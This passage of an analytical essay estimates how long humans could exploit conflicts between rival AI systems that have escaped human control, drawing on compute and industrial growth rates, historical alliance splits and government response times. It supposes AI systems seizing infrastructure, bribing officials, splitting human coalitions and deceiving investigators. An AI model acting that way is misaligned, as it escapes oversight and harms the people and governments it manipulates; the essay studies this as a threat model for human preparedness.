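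A struggle between AI systems might resemble either kind of work. Breaking into a rival's computers has a clear test, which is whether the attacker gets in. There is no such test for judging whether a former ally will keep a promise, and producing more words per second may not help much with that. The estimates of how long humans would take are also uncertain, because they come from engineers who were pleased with the results and describe work that no team actually did. Ratios of about 4 to 33 are therefore reasonable for checkable software work in 2026, but not for every part of a contest between AI systems.

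### Chips and electricity

Even an AI system that thinks fifty times faster than a person is limited by the number of chips that exist. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, although the evidence is rough. If both trends continue, rival systems will be competing for computing capacity that is already scarce.

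A shortage of chips could prolong an opening. System E, which lost a third of its computing power in the earlier example, could restore its machines from backup, perhaps within hours. If a fire had instead destroyed a third of its chips, E would have to add half as many as it had left, which would take about four months if its stock grew at the worldwide rate. E could seize or buy chips that others were using, but their owners might resist or ask for something in return. More efficient software might restore E's former output sooner, but its rivals could probably use similar improvements, so E would not necessarily regain its lead.

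New chips also need electricity and buildings. The International Energy Agency finds in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that grid connections are holding back the growth of data centres, as are shortages of memory, power equipment and the packaging that joins chips together. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Even if an AI system designed a better electrical transformer overnight, a factory might still take many months to make it.

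### Factories and robots

To operate without people, an AI system must eventually have robots to do their physical work. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types. Output cannot rise much above that trend until new factories open. Most parts are plentiful, but the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gear mechanisms in a robot's joints, would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, so reducers will not be the first obstacle. At the average rate of growth, production would take about 15 years to reach the limit.

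That trend could change if AI took over the planning and then the labour. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories build more robots and more factories without human labour. With present physical technology, the number of factories might double about once a year. The third phase is atomic-scale manufacturing, which could be much faster but relies on technology that does not yet exist.

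A doubling time of one year means that factories and robots take a year to produce as much equipment as they started with. Using standard data on American industry, Binder (2026) similarly estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling every week, and whether supplies of natural resources would prevent it.

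The doubling time determines how much a rival could change its physical position during a short opening:

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot production, recent average | 3 years | 2% | 10 years |
| Capacity to run AI models | 7 months | 11% | 1.9 years |
| Fully automated economy | 1 year | 6% | 3.3 years |
| Weekly doubling | 1 week | about 20-fold | 23 days |

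Under any of the first three rates, a system that needed human electricity at the start of a month would probably still need it at the end. Weekly doubling would remove that protection. The estimates for automated industry assume that AI can already do nearly all human work and that no one attacks the factories. Rivals at war might destroy equipment faster than they could make it.

If AI systems in the early phase grow by directing human workers, they depend on those workers, who could bargain by withholding their labor. To do so, the workers would need to know whom they were working for and be able to refuse together. An AI system that hired people through ordinary companies might get its factories built before any government noticed.

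### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. A new method has to become a useful product, and then businesses have to reorganise around it. Factories that switched from steam to electricity took about forty years to see large gains in productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

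This argument is strong for companies that must decide whether to buy AI. It is weaker for systems that have escaped human control, because they do not have to persuade a cautious manager before using their own new software. Some human organisations have also moved quickly. Bun's new version was in daily use within weeks, and the rapid growth in demand for tokens suggests that Bun is not an isolated case.

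Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still matters wherever a rival depends on people, such as the staff of a port. The rival could try to bribe or threaten the port's managers, or replace the staff with robots, but it cannot get robots quickly. Human organisations can also delay deliberately, as AI companies sometimes do with their own models, but this works only on systems that still need their cooperation.

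### How much fifty-fold thinking shortens a contest

These limits can be combined in one calculation. Imagine a contest that would last 30 days at human pace. A fraction f of that time goes on thinking and talking, and the rest goes on physical steps such as moving equipment. If AI systems do the thinking and talking fifty times faster and nothing else changes, the window becomes

30 × (f/50 + 1 − f) days.

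The form comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part originally took.

If half the contest is thinking and talking, f is 0.5. The 15 days of thinking shrink to 0.3 days, while the 15 days of physical work remain, so the window lasts 15.3 days. If f is 0.9, 27 days of thinking shrink to about half a day, and the three days of physical work bring the window to about 3.5 days. If the whole contest is thinking, the window is 0.6 days, or 14.4 hours, as in the earlier example of two allies that quarrel and reconcile.

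Humans who need 10 days to respond would be in time for the 15.3-day window but not the 3.5-day one. Their response time equals the window when f is about 0.68. If the systems could think infinitely fast, that value would fall only to 0.67. Once AI systems are fifty times faster than people, further speed therefore has little effect on whether a 10-day response is in time, and the share of the contest that requires physical work matters far more.

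The formula is too simple, partly because it assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other, but a system can plan its next move while a turbine is being shipped. That planning adds no delay, so doing it faster would not shorten the total time.

A more serious weakness is that f can change. A system that has lost its electricity supplier could spend months building generators, but it could also spend an hour finding another supplier, or rewrite its software to use less power. Both alternatives replace a slow physical step with faster digital work. Humans who count on a 15-day delay may find that the rival has avoided it. The calculation is therefore most reliable for steps with no known substitute, but a system more capable than people might know of substitutes that they do not.

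### Openings sorted by what limits them

Openings that depend on negotiation or software are likely to close soonest. A 30-day contest consisting entirely of software work would last about 22 hours at Bun's ratio of 33. Even at GitHub's lowest ratio, 3.6, it would last only 8.3 days, too short for a 10-day response. Reconciliation between estranged allies is also likely to be quick, unless they want physical proof of each other's good faith. Humans could use such openings only if they had already prepared an offer or an action.

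When computing power is the limit, the opening might last for weeks or months. A system that has lost chips must wait for new ones, take them from someone else, or manage with less. People who run a chip plant or a large data centre could have real influence during that time. But if the system has only lost access to its chips, for example through a corrupted file, a software repair could restore it within a day. Before relying on a long opening, officials would need to know which kind of damage had occurred, and the damaged system would have a strong incentive to mislead them.

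Territory and industry offer the most lasting openings, at least while automated factories are not doubling every week, because a rival cannot quickly replace a power station, a mine or a railway. But missiles can arrive within minutes, so a system that depends on a particular factory might lose it in an afternoon, along with its reason to bargain with the people who run it. Slow construction preserves the opening only while rivals prefer to capture industrial equipment or trade for it rather than destroy it.

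The slowness of physical construction helps humans most when they already have what a rival needs. A rival needs months to build generators, but a utility with spare electricity and an existing line to the rival's data centre can start supplying it by closing a switch. The people running the utility can therefore spend a week negotiating the price and still deliver power long before the generators would be ready.

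The same slowness works against humans when they have to build something first. Suppose the rival needs 120 days to finish its own generators, but the utility would need 200 days to build a line to the data centre. Even if a cabinet agreed to the deal in an hour, the line would be ready 80 days after the generators. Humans trying to retake a water network would have a similar problem if the pumps could no longer run without the AI system's software and they had to order manual controls from abroad. Spare parts and engineers near the site could shorten that response more than faster meetings would.

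## Historical cases: how long splits between rival powers could be exploited

States have often profited from quarrels among their rivals. In the six cases below, the chance to do so lasted between six weeks and about 70 years. Some of the dates are approximate because it is rarely clear exactly when a private quarrel began.

| Split between | Begins | Outsiders recognise it | They act | The chance closes |
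|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria and its Balkan allies | 29 June 1913 | At once | 21 July 1913 | 10 August 1913 |
| Russia and Austria | 5 January 1762 | January 1762 | 5 May 1762 | 9 July 1762 |
| The Aztecs and the Spaniards | April 1519 | September 1519 | September 1519 | August 1521 |
| Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union | March 1948 | June 1948 | September 1949 | June 1955 |
| China and the Soviet Union | 1956 | December 1960 | February 1972 | May 1989 |
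| France and England in North America | 1689 | At once | 1701 | September 1760 |

### Chances that lasted weeks or months

In the First Balkan War, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro drove the Ottoman Empire out of nearly all its European land. Bulgarian and Serbian troops took the city of Edirne in March 1913, after a siege of almost five months. The victors then quarrelled over the territory, and on 29 June Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece. About three weeks later the Ottomans marched back into Edirne. Bulgaria had sent most of its army against its former allies, leaving only about 4,000 men in the area to face more than 200,000 Ottoman troops.

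The Ottomans could move quickly because the war between their enemies was public and their own army was already in the field. Their government mainly had to decide whether to defy the European powers, which had just overseen a peace treaty that gave Edirne away. Bulgaria made peace with its neighbours on 10 August and could then have turned its army against the Ottomans, but the country was exhausted. In September it accepted the loss of Edirne, which is still Turkish.

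By the start of 1762, Russia and Austria had brought Frederick the Great of Prussia close to defeat in the Seven Years' War. Prussia's chance came when Empress Elizabeth of Russia died on 5 January. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and immediately opened peace talks. Under a treaty signed on 5 May, Russia returned all the Prussian land it had occupied. Peter then sent troops to fight on Frederick's side, but Peter's wife, Catherine, overthrew him on 9 July and soon recalled the troops.

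Frederick used even the last few days by persuading the Russian commander to delay his departure, so that the Austrians at Burkersdorf had to guard against Russian troops who had no intention of fighting. Frederick won the battle on 21 July. Catherine stayed out of the war, and in February 1763 Austria made a peace that left Prussia with the disputed province of Silesia.

Both opportunities were brief, but the gains lasted because reversing them would have meant another war. Similarly, an AI system that hands a water network back to humans during a conflict might later decide that the network is not worth retaking. But if retaking it required only a stolen password, humans could lose it again as soon as the conflict ended.

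### Chances that lasted years or decades

Stalin withdrew his advisers from Yugoslavia in March 1948, and in June the Cominform, a Soviet-led organisation of Communist parties, expelled the Yugoslav party. Both sides presented the quarrel as ideological, but they were also competing for influence in the Balkans, especially in Albania and the Greek civil war.

Because the expulsion was public, Western governments had little to detect, and American officials were discussing their response within days. But the first American loan came only in September 1949, and a military aid agreement followed in 1951. The West had already benefited in July 1949, when the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed his border to the Communist guerrillas fighting in Greece. Yugoslavia gained money, weapons and a better chance of surviving as an independent state. It partly reconciled with Moscow in 1955, two years after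 Stalin's death, but never rejoined the Soviet bloc.

The split between China and the Soviet Union was much harder to recognise. Ford notes that many scholars date its start to 1956, when the two parties disagreed over how to build Communism and how hard to press the West. In January of that year, American intelligence agencies jointly predicted that nothing would significantly weaken the alliance before the end of 1960. Outside experts made similar mistakes. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* recounts that the scholar Allen Whiting concluded in 1955 that the Chinese criticisms of Soviet aid came from people too far below the party leadership to threaten the alliance.

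The agencies' joint view changed within four months. In August 1960 they still thought the forces holding the alliance together would outweigh those dividing it for the next five years. On 6 December they concluded that the two sides were unlikely to resolve their fundamental differences. Ford gives three reasons for the change. Moscow had suddenly ordered its experts in China to leave within a month, Soviet and Chinese delegates had denounced one another at Communist meetings, and Western intelligence services had obtained copies of many of the angry letters the two parties had circulated.

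American leaders then took more than 11 years to make full use of this knowledge. State Department planners seriously discussed a permanent split in January 1962, and by July 1963 the agency was circulating a secret memorandum, *Implications of the Sino-Soviet Rupture for the US*. But President Johnson was soon preoccupied with Vietnam, where China and the Soviet Union appeared to be cooperating, which revived the image of a united enemy. Ford adds that Democrats were vulnerable to the charge of having "lost" China to Communism, so a Republican president could approach Beijing more easily. President Nixon went there in February 1972, three years after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border. According to The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries*, the policy improved American relations with both countries.

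The United States took almost five years to notice the split between China and the Soviet Union, and more than twice as long to decide on a response and carry it out. The opportunity lasted because the two countries did not restore normal relations until 1989. Deciding in advance what to offer China if the split proved real would have helped the Americans more than better intelligence.

### How much the fear of a staged split cost

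As vice-president, Nixon had been among the doubters. Ford reports that in December 1959 he asked whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, might be trying to build up the appearance of a quarrel, and in 1960 he asked again whether the CIA was sure. In June 1960, President Eisenhower told the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek that he agreed the Communist bloc worked as one.

The defector Golitsyn gave the best-known version of the theory that the split was staged, but it came too late to cause this early delay. He arrived in the West in 1961, a year after the American agencies had accepted the split as real, and his theory remained a minority view in the CIA.

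Most of the doubters Ford quotes thought the quarrel was real but shallow. Ambassador George Kennan predicted in May 1962 that the two partners would have little choice but to suppress their differences. John McCone, then head of the CIA, did not expect a final break even in July 1963. At one meeting, CIA specialists in Communist theory told colleagues that the dispute was a mere "nonantagonistic" contradiction and that anyone who saw a clash of national interests had a 19th-century mind. However, one of the analysts who first spotted the split later recalled that the doubters had long called it a fraud, so the two kinds of doubt are hard to separate completely.

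Humans would need different evidence to show that a quarrel between rival AI systems is genuine than to show that it will last. A costly loss, such as China's loss of the Soviet experts, can help show that a quarrel is genuine. To show that it will last, humans would also need to know what each side stands to gain from making up. The CIA analysts who judged this best relied on their knowledge of past relations between China and Russia. Rival AI systems might have only a few months of shared history, much of it in messages that no human had read.

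Analysts also took a risk by being right early. Ford interviewed one analyst who refused to give up the unpopular view, received a bad performance report and left the office. Senior officers weakened warnings in draft reports. An intelligence service watching AI systems could respond faster by letting analysts send dissenting views directly to the officials who decide.

### Weaker parties between stronger rivals

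Humans facing rival AI systems might be more like a small nation caught between two empires than like the United States in 1972. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State, lived between the French on the St Lawrence River and the English on the Hudson. When war between the two empires reached America in 1689, the Haudenosaunee fought alongside the English and suffered badly from French attacks.

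In the summer of 1701, Haudenosaunee diplomats made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed their friendship with the English at Albany. The confederacy stayed largely neutral for most of the next half-century, and both empires courted it with trade and gifts because each feared it would join the other. Its diplomats met regularly with officials from both empires, so they were less likely than Ruthenis's tribesman to be undercut between meetings.

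The balance ended when Britain defeated France. By 1759, many Haudenosaunee warriors were helping the British, who took Montreal in September 1760. The British commander soon cut back the gifts. In 1763, France ceded its claims east of the Mississippi to Britain in a treaty that no Native nation signed. Within about 25 years of the French defeat, after the American Revolution had divided the confederacy, the Haudenosaunee had lost most of their land. They had gained two generations of influence, but Britain gained the most from the French defeat.

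Tlaxcala, an independent state in central Mexico, had much less time to exploit a split between rival powers. The Aztecs had surrounded it and restricted its trade. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast in April 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. When he reached Tlaxcala in September, its army fought him. According to Spanish accounts, this was partly because he was travelling with subjects of the Aztec ruler and the Tlaxcalans took him for an Aztec ally. After several battles, they allied with him instead.

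The Tlaxcalans were in their strongest position in July 1520, after the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Later chronicles report that Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance and that Tlaxcala's lords debated the offer before refusing it. The Tlaxcalans later maintained that the Spaniards had promised them freedom from tribute and a share of the conquests. Mohseni's bargaining model leaves out the kind of desperate need for help that the Spaniards had.

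After the Aztec capital fell in August 1521, Tlaxcala had no other power to turn to. The Spaniards kept some of their promises, and Tlaxcala retained its own government and various privileges. But it also paid tribute in maize, and its leaders spent decades petitioning the Spanish crown. Spain gained an empire, and the Tlaxcalans fared better than the Aztecs, although epidemics killed most of the population in both places.

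Both nations lost their bargaining power once one rival had won. Helping the stronger rival hastened that loss, while refusing to help risked leaving them with no claim on the winner. A human group that sells electricity to one of two warring AI systems would face the same choice. It would do better to insist on payment during the war, in a form the winner could not easily take back, than to rely on promises for afterwards.

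### How much time the outsiders had to spare

The outsiders in all six cases acted in time, but often with little time to spare. For Prussia, the window lasted about 1.5 times as long as it took anyone to act. The ratio was about 1.9 for the Ottomans, 2 for the United States and China, and between 5 and 6 for Yugoslavia, the Haudenosaunee and Tlaxcala. If the rivals had moved ten times faster and the outsiders had not, the outsiders would have been too late in all six cases.

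That comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because people who have decades to act seldom hurry. Suppose the outsiders had needed only 10 days to respond, as in the earlier examples. The Balkan window lasted 42 days, so they would have been too late if the rivals had moved more than about four times as fast. The limit would have been 18 times as fast for the Russian window, about 260 for the Yugoslav one, and about 1,200 for the Chinese one. If the rivals had moved at fifty times human speed, a 10-day response would have missed the Balkan and Russian windows but been in time for the other four.

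These cases probably overstate how long splits between rivals could usually be exploited, because historians remember the splits that someone exploited. A quarrel that ended before any outsider noticed would leave little trace. Six cases are also too few to show what is typical.

Every participant in these cases was human, and slow messages delayed the rivals as well as the outsiders. News of Elizabeth's death took time to reach Frederick, but any envoys Austria sent to win Peter back had to travel the same bad roads. In a rivalry among AI systems, only the humans' messages and meetings would be slow. Simulated alliances between AI agents can leave out the human participants, but their stakes are artificial.

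### How often alliances end

Broader collections of alliances are less biased towards famous cases. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 military alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, excluding treaties that only promised not to attack. The alliances that had ended by 2001 had lasted 9.3 years on average, though the paper's averages for each type of ending imply a figure closer to 10.6.

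Many of these alliances ended without a betrayal. One side broke the terms in 105 cases, and in 75 the partners replaced the alliance with a new agreement that changed their main obligations. Another 47 ended as planned, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force or had continued under new agreements with the same main obligations.

Leeds and Savun then estimated how various changes affected the risk that an alliance would end early because one member broke it or both renegotiated its main terms. The risk rose by 88 per cent if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent since the alliance began. For an alliance with a 5 per cent chance of ending early in the next year, this would raise the chance to about 9 per cent. A substantial change in a member's political institutions raised the risk by 53 per cent, and a large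 fall in outside threats raised it by 62 per cent, although that result was sensitive to how they defined a large fall.

The risk more than tripled when a member made a new alliance with someone else. Leeds and Savun warn that this figure is probably misleading, because states that already want to leave an alliance often look for a new partner first. That search could still be a useful warning sign for an outsider. An AI system that starts looking for a second electricity supplier may be about to leave its first.

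The risk that one partner would break an alliance was 62 per cent lower when the partners had also agreed to cooperate on other matters, such as trade. Close military coordination in peacetime was associated with about twice the risk. Leeds and Savun had expected it to hold allies together, and they suggest that some ambitious agreements may collapse early in disputes over how to carry them out. Syria and Libya, for example, agreed in 1980 to integrate their armed forces completely and soon fell out over how to do it.

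Bennett (1997), in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration*, found that 207 alliances between 1816 and 1984 became more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted. Unlike Leeds and Savun, Bennett found no clear effect from a change of regime. The results may differ partly because Bennett looked at changes within five-year periods, whereas Leeds and Savun compared each year with the year the alliance began.

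These studies measure how long alliances last, which helps predict how often openings would occur but not how long each opening would last. If alliances between AI systems followed the same pattern fifty times faster, a typical one would last about ten weeks. The systems' relative power might also change quickly, so humans could see many alliances break and still miss every opening if the former allies found new partners within hours.

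### Deliberate attempts to divide opponents

Outsiders can also try to cause a split, which political scientists call a wedge strategy. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the attempts most likely to have large effects use selective accommodation, offering concessions to one opponent to isolate another. In August 1939, Germany offered the Soviet Union territory in eastern Europe and so kept it from joining Britain and France. That arrangement lasted 22 months, until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Britain was less successful in its attempts to keep Italy away from Germany in the same period, and Italy declared war on Britain in June 1940.

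Spain stayed out of the Second World War even though it had a chance to seize Gibraltar and parts of Morocco with German help. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (Crawford, 2008) treats this as a case of wedge strategy that leading theories of alliances cannot explain. Britain's navy could allow or block shipments of food and fuel that Spain urgently needed, and in return Britain asked only that Spain do nothing.

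This fits Crawford's advice at a 2022 seminar, as summarised in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022). A state trying to divide its opponents should ask whether it can outbid the main adversary on what the target cares about most, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and soon enough. It should also consider whether making the target neutral would be enough, since winning it over completely may require too much, and check that its own allies agree.

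Recent attempts to divide allies have a poor record. CNA (2022), an American research organisation, studied six efforts by China and Russia to weaken American alliances between 2013 and 2021. Only one clearly succeeded, when Russia used arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Russia failed to keep Germany neutral over Ukraine and failed to turn Greece against NATO when North Macedonia was about to join. Heavy pressure sometimes backfired, as when China pushed Australia closer to the United States. The cases each covered one to five years, far longer than humans might have if AI systems can settle a dispute in hours.

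Rewards may not always work better than threats. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa argues that there are enough historical counterexamples to contradict Crawford's claim, and that states coerce a target when its strong support for their adversary seriously threatens them. One of the CNA analysts suggested that the United States had divided China and the Soviet Union by applying pressure first and offering rewards later. But for years many American policymakers did not believe the two were splitting, so it is hard to know how much of this was deliberate.

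Humans would probably find rewards more practical than threats against stronger AI systems, but humans would also be vulnerable to wedge strategies. Crawford points out that an adversary can paralyse NATO's decisions by winning over one member, even a very weak one, because the alliance requires unanimity. An AI system could do the same to a coalition of governments by offering one of them cheap electricity or a cure for a common disease.

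### Which causes of long splits could keep AI systems apart

Ideology was only part of the cause of the two longest Cold War splits. The CIA analysts who predicted the Chinese-Soviet break insisted that the main cause was a conflict between national interests, and Ford thinks later events proved them right. Ideology still made compromise difficult, because each party wanted to lead the same movement and could not accept the other's doctrine without losing authority. Two AI systems with different goals might divide the available resources between them. They would be more likely to remain rivals if both insisted on something they could not share, such as sole control of a communications network.

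Geography is a more promising cause of lasting splits. China had lost more than 500,000 square miles of territory to tsarist Russia, and neither country could move away from the border. AI software can move, but it depends on power stations and chip factories that can't. Two AI systems that need the same scarce electricity might remain at odds for as long as it stays scarce, however quickly they negotiate. People living near those power stations might also gain influence from their location, as the Haudenosaunee did, if the systems preferred dealing with them to removing them.

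Mistrust can last a long time. Mao was still complaining in 1956 about Soviet instructions from the 1920s that had led to disaster for the Chinese Communists, and the Yugoslavs could reconcile with Moscow only after Stalin died. AI systems might overcome such mistrust in minutes by inspecting one another's code, but each would have to be sure that the code it inspected was the code its rival ran. Mistrust might also persist because a system could keep a perfect record of every past betrayal.

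A change of leader created Prussia's chance in 1762, and another ended it six months later. Frederick had his land back before the second change, when Catherine took power. An AI system could go through a similar reversal in a single afternoon if an update changed its goals and then its operators, or the system itself, restored the old version. Humans who made a deal with the updated system would need to get what it had promised them before the old version returned.

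## Records of how fast governments and international bodies respond

In the earlier examples, humans had 10 days to notice an opening, decide what to do and act. Governments have sometimes moved that fast once they knew about a problem, as the United States did when it found Soviet missiles in Cuba. They have taken weeks or months when the warning was unclear or when they first had to pass a law. Noticing a problem can also take longer than deciding and acting, especially if someone is hiding it.

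*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) divides response time into nearly the same three steps, but also accounts for how precise and binding the resulting measures are. Otherwise, an organisation that issued a vague appeal within hours would look faster than one that spent a week arranging real help.

### Decisions in international crises

The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic database, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Because most crises involve more than one state, it contains 1,131 cases of a state in crisis. The codebook for an earlier version, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003), explains how researchers count the days each state took to respond. The count starts when the leaders perceive a threat and normally stops on the day they settle on their main response, so it excludes the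 time taken to notice the threat and to carry out the response.

The codebook gives no average, but its method can be applied to a single case. President Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and gave final approval for a naval blockade on 21 October. The codebook counts the day of the threat as day 1, so his response took six days. This excludes the time before 16 October, when missiles had already been arriving for about a month.

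Democracies seem to be slower to use force. *The democratic patience* (Kenealy, 2024) analysed nearly 950 cases of states in crisis. Among states that responded with violence, democracies were about 40 per cent less likely to respond at any given moment. If a dictatorship had a steady 10 per cent chance of responding each day, it would wait 10 days on average, while a similar democracy would have a 6 per cent chance and wait about 17. Kenealy argues that democratic institutions give leaders reasons to delay, so the difference does not show that democracies were unable to respond faster. It also may not apply to peaceful responses, such as offering electricity to an AI system.

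People who are already fighting can respond much sooner. *Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) used United Nations records of cross-border attacks between Israel and Gaza from 2007 to 2017, timed to within five minutes. On average, Israel reacted to the previous attack after about 40 minutes and Gazan militants after about 50. Israel took more than a day in 8 per cent of cases, which alone would raise the mean to nearly two hours, so these averages are probably medians.

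Reactions this fast would fit easily into the 14.4-hour window of the earlier example. But both sides in Gaza had weapons ready and had made the same kind of decision many times, while a government considering its first deal with an AI system would have no such routine. Some attacks may also have followed an existing plan and had little to do with the previous attack.

### Disease outbreaks

Public health has unusually good records of all three steps. Dozens of countries now use the 7-1-7 target, which the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives developed. The target is for health workers to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start and notify the responsible authority within 1 day. The authority then has 7 days to complete the early response, which includes laboratory tests, infection control in hospitals, advice to the public and a system for coordinating the work.

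Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied this standard to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 27 per cent met all three parts. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that half of 1,435 events in Thailand met all three. The table gives the median time for each step and the share of events that met the target.

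| | Detect | Notify | Complete early response | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 6 days (54%) | 0 days (71%) | 8 days (49%) | 27% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 0 days (85%) | 0 days (73%) | 2 days (83%) | 50% |

The two rows cover different countries and different kinds of event, so they do not show that the world became faster. Officials in the five countries also chose which events to include, partly based on whether they had the data. Still, both studies suggest that passing on a warning usually takes less than a day. In the five countries, detection and response took most of the time.

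In the five-country study, 80 per cent of responses began within a day of notification, but fewer than half were complete within a week. The median response took 3 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, and 31 days for vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles. Vaccine-preventable diseases are familiar, but a mass vaccination campaign needs staff and supplies. One in ten outbreaks of these diseases met the response target in the five-country study. The 7-1-7 Alliance's more recent *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) found a better but still poor rate of 39 per cent.

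Some outbreaks took much longer than the median to detect, and one in the five countries went undetected for 157 days. The most common cause of late detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and Bochner and colleagues traced 61 per cent of detection problems to clinics, hospitals and local communities. People in similar positions might be the first to see signs of conflict between AI systems. For example, an engineer at a power station might notice a sudden change in a data centre's demand for electricity. If nobody had told the engineer what such a change could mean, a government's analysts might not hear about it for weeks.

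Practice seems to help governments respond faster. Uganda detected a 2025 Ebola outbreak in 10 days and began its response within one day, according to Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*. Detection took three days longer than the target allows. Health authorities had used earlier outbreaks to find where they were losing time, such as in laboratory testing and in private clinics that missed cases. The article is by an executive of Resolve to Save Lives, which has an interest in the target's success.

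Noticing a secret conflict between rival AI systems would probably take longer than detecting a disease outbreak, because the systems, unlike a virus, could read the news and change their behaviour to mislead investigators. Outbreak detection times may be a better guide to conflicts that neither side can hide.

### Wars, epidemics and bank failures

Dated cases show how the steps fit together in a national or international emergency. "Action" in the table means the first major use of the measure officials had decided on.

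| Emergency | Begins | Officials learn of it | Main decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of South Korea | 25 June 1950 | Same day | 27 June 1950 | 5 July 1950 |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Mid-September 1962 | 15 October 1962 | 21 October 1962 | 24 October 1962 |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 15 September 2008 | Same day | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | Varied by country |
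| Run on Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | Same day | 12 March 2023 | 13 March 2023 |

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the United Nations Security Council met the same day and called on the North to withdraw. Two days later it recommended that member states help defend South Korea. American aircraft soon joined the fighting, and American ground troops fought their first battle on 5 July. The Council could agree so quickly because the Soviet Union, which had a veto, was boycotting its meetings in a dispute over who should represent China.

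The Council was nearly as quick to vote when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It voted on a draft resolution the next day, but Russia vetoed it, and the Council has never demanded that Russia withdraw. The outcomes of the two cases differed because a member willing to use its veto was present this time. As with NATO, an AI system could block the Council by winning over a single member, but it would have to be one of the five with a veto.

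In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, most of the delay in the American response came before President Kennedy knew about the missiles, so a faster decision could not have removed it. Soviet ships were delivering the missiles by mid-September, but American spy planes did not photograph the sites until 14 October, partly because officials feared losing a plane to Cuban air defences. Analysts identified the missiles the next day. The blockade began nine days after that, more than five weeks after the first missiles arrived.

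In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government acted faster when it already had the legal power it needed. On 16 September, one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve used a power dating from the 1930s to agree to lend 85 billion dollars to the insurer AIG. A wider rescue of the banks needed a new law. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September, and the House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September. Share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised law on 3 October. The first large payments to banks followed on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's bankruptcy filing.

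Regulators responded to the run on Silicon Valley Bank within days, without needing a new law. The bank announced a large loss on Wednesday, 8 March 2023, and customers withdrew 42 billion dollars the next day. Washington Mutual's customers had withdrawn about 17 billion dollars in the ten days before it failed in 2008. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning. By Sunday evening, they had promised to protect all its deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit, and customers had access to their money on Monday.

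The response that weekend was among the fastest large government actions on record, but it followed a long period of inaction. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had known about serious weaknesses at the bank and had been slow to make managers correct them. Officials acted within days once there was a run, but before then supervisors had only a growing list of problems, any of which might have turned out to be harmless.

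International health warnings have been slower. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. It took longer in the West African Ebola epidemic, when it received official notice of cases in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until early August (Busby, Grépin and Youde, 2016, *Ebola*).

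An expert panel later attributed the slow Ebola response partly to unreliable reports from affected areas, poor communication within the WHO and difficult negotiations with governments (Medical Xpress, 2015). The WHO had also known about the outbreak for months before it recognised, in August or September, that controlling the disease required a combination of surveillance, work with local communities and medical care. A government could similarly detect a conflict between AI systems without understanding what either side needed.

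Outside the WHO cases, officials took between 4 and 43 days to act after they learned of the emergency, and 10 days or less in three of the four cases. Those three responses would have fit within the 15.3-day window calculated earlier for a contest that was half physical work. But if the window opened when the missiles began to arrive in Cuba, the American response would have missed it by more than three weeks. The window would also have closed before the first payment under the bank rescue law. None of these responses would have met the 14.4-hour window.

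These are famous emergencies, and three of them began with an event that nobody could overlook, so they are better evidence of how fast governments can act than of how fast they usually act.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

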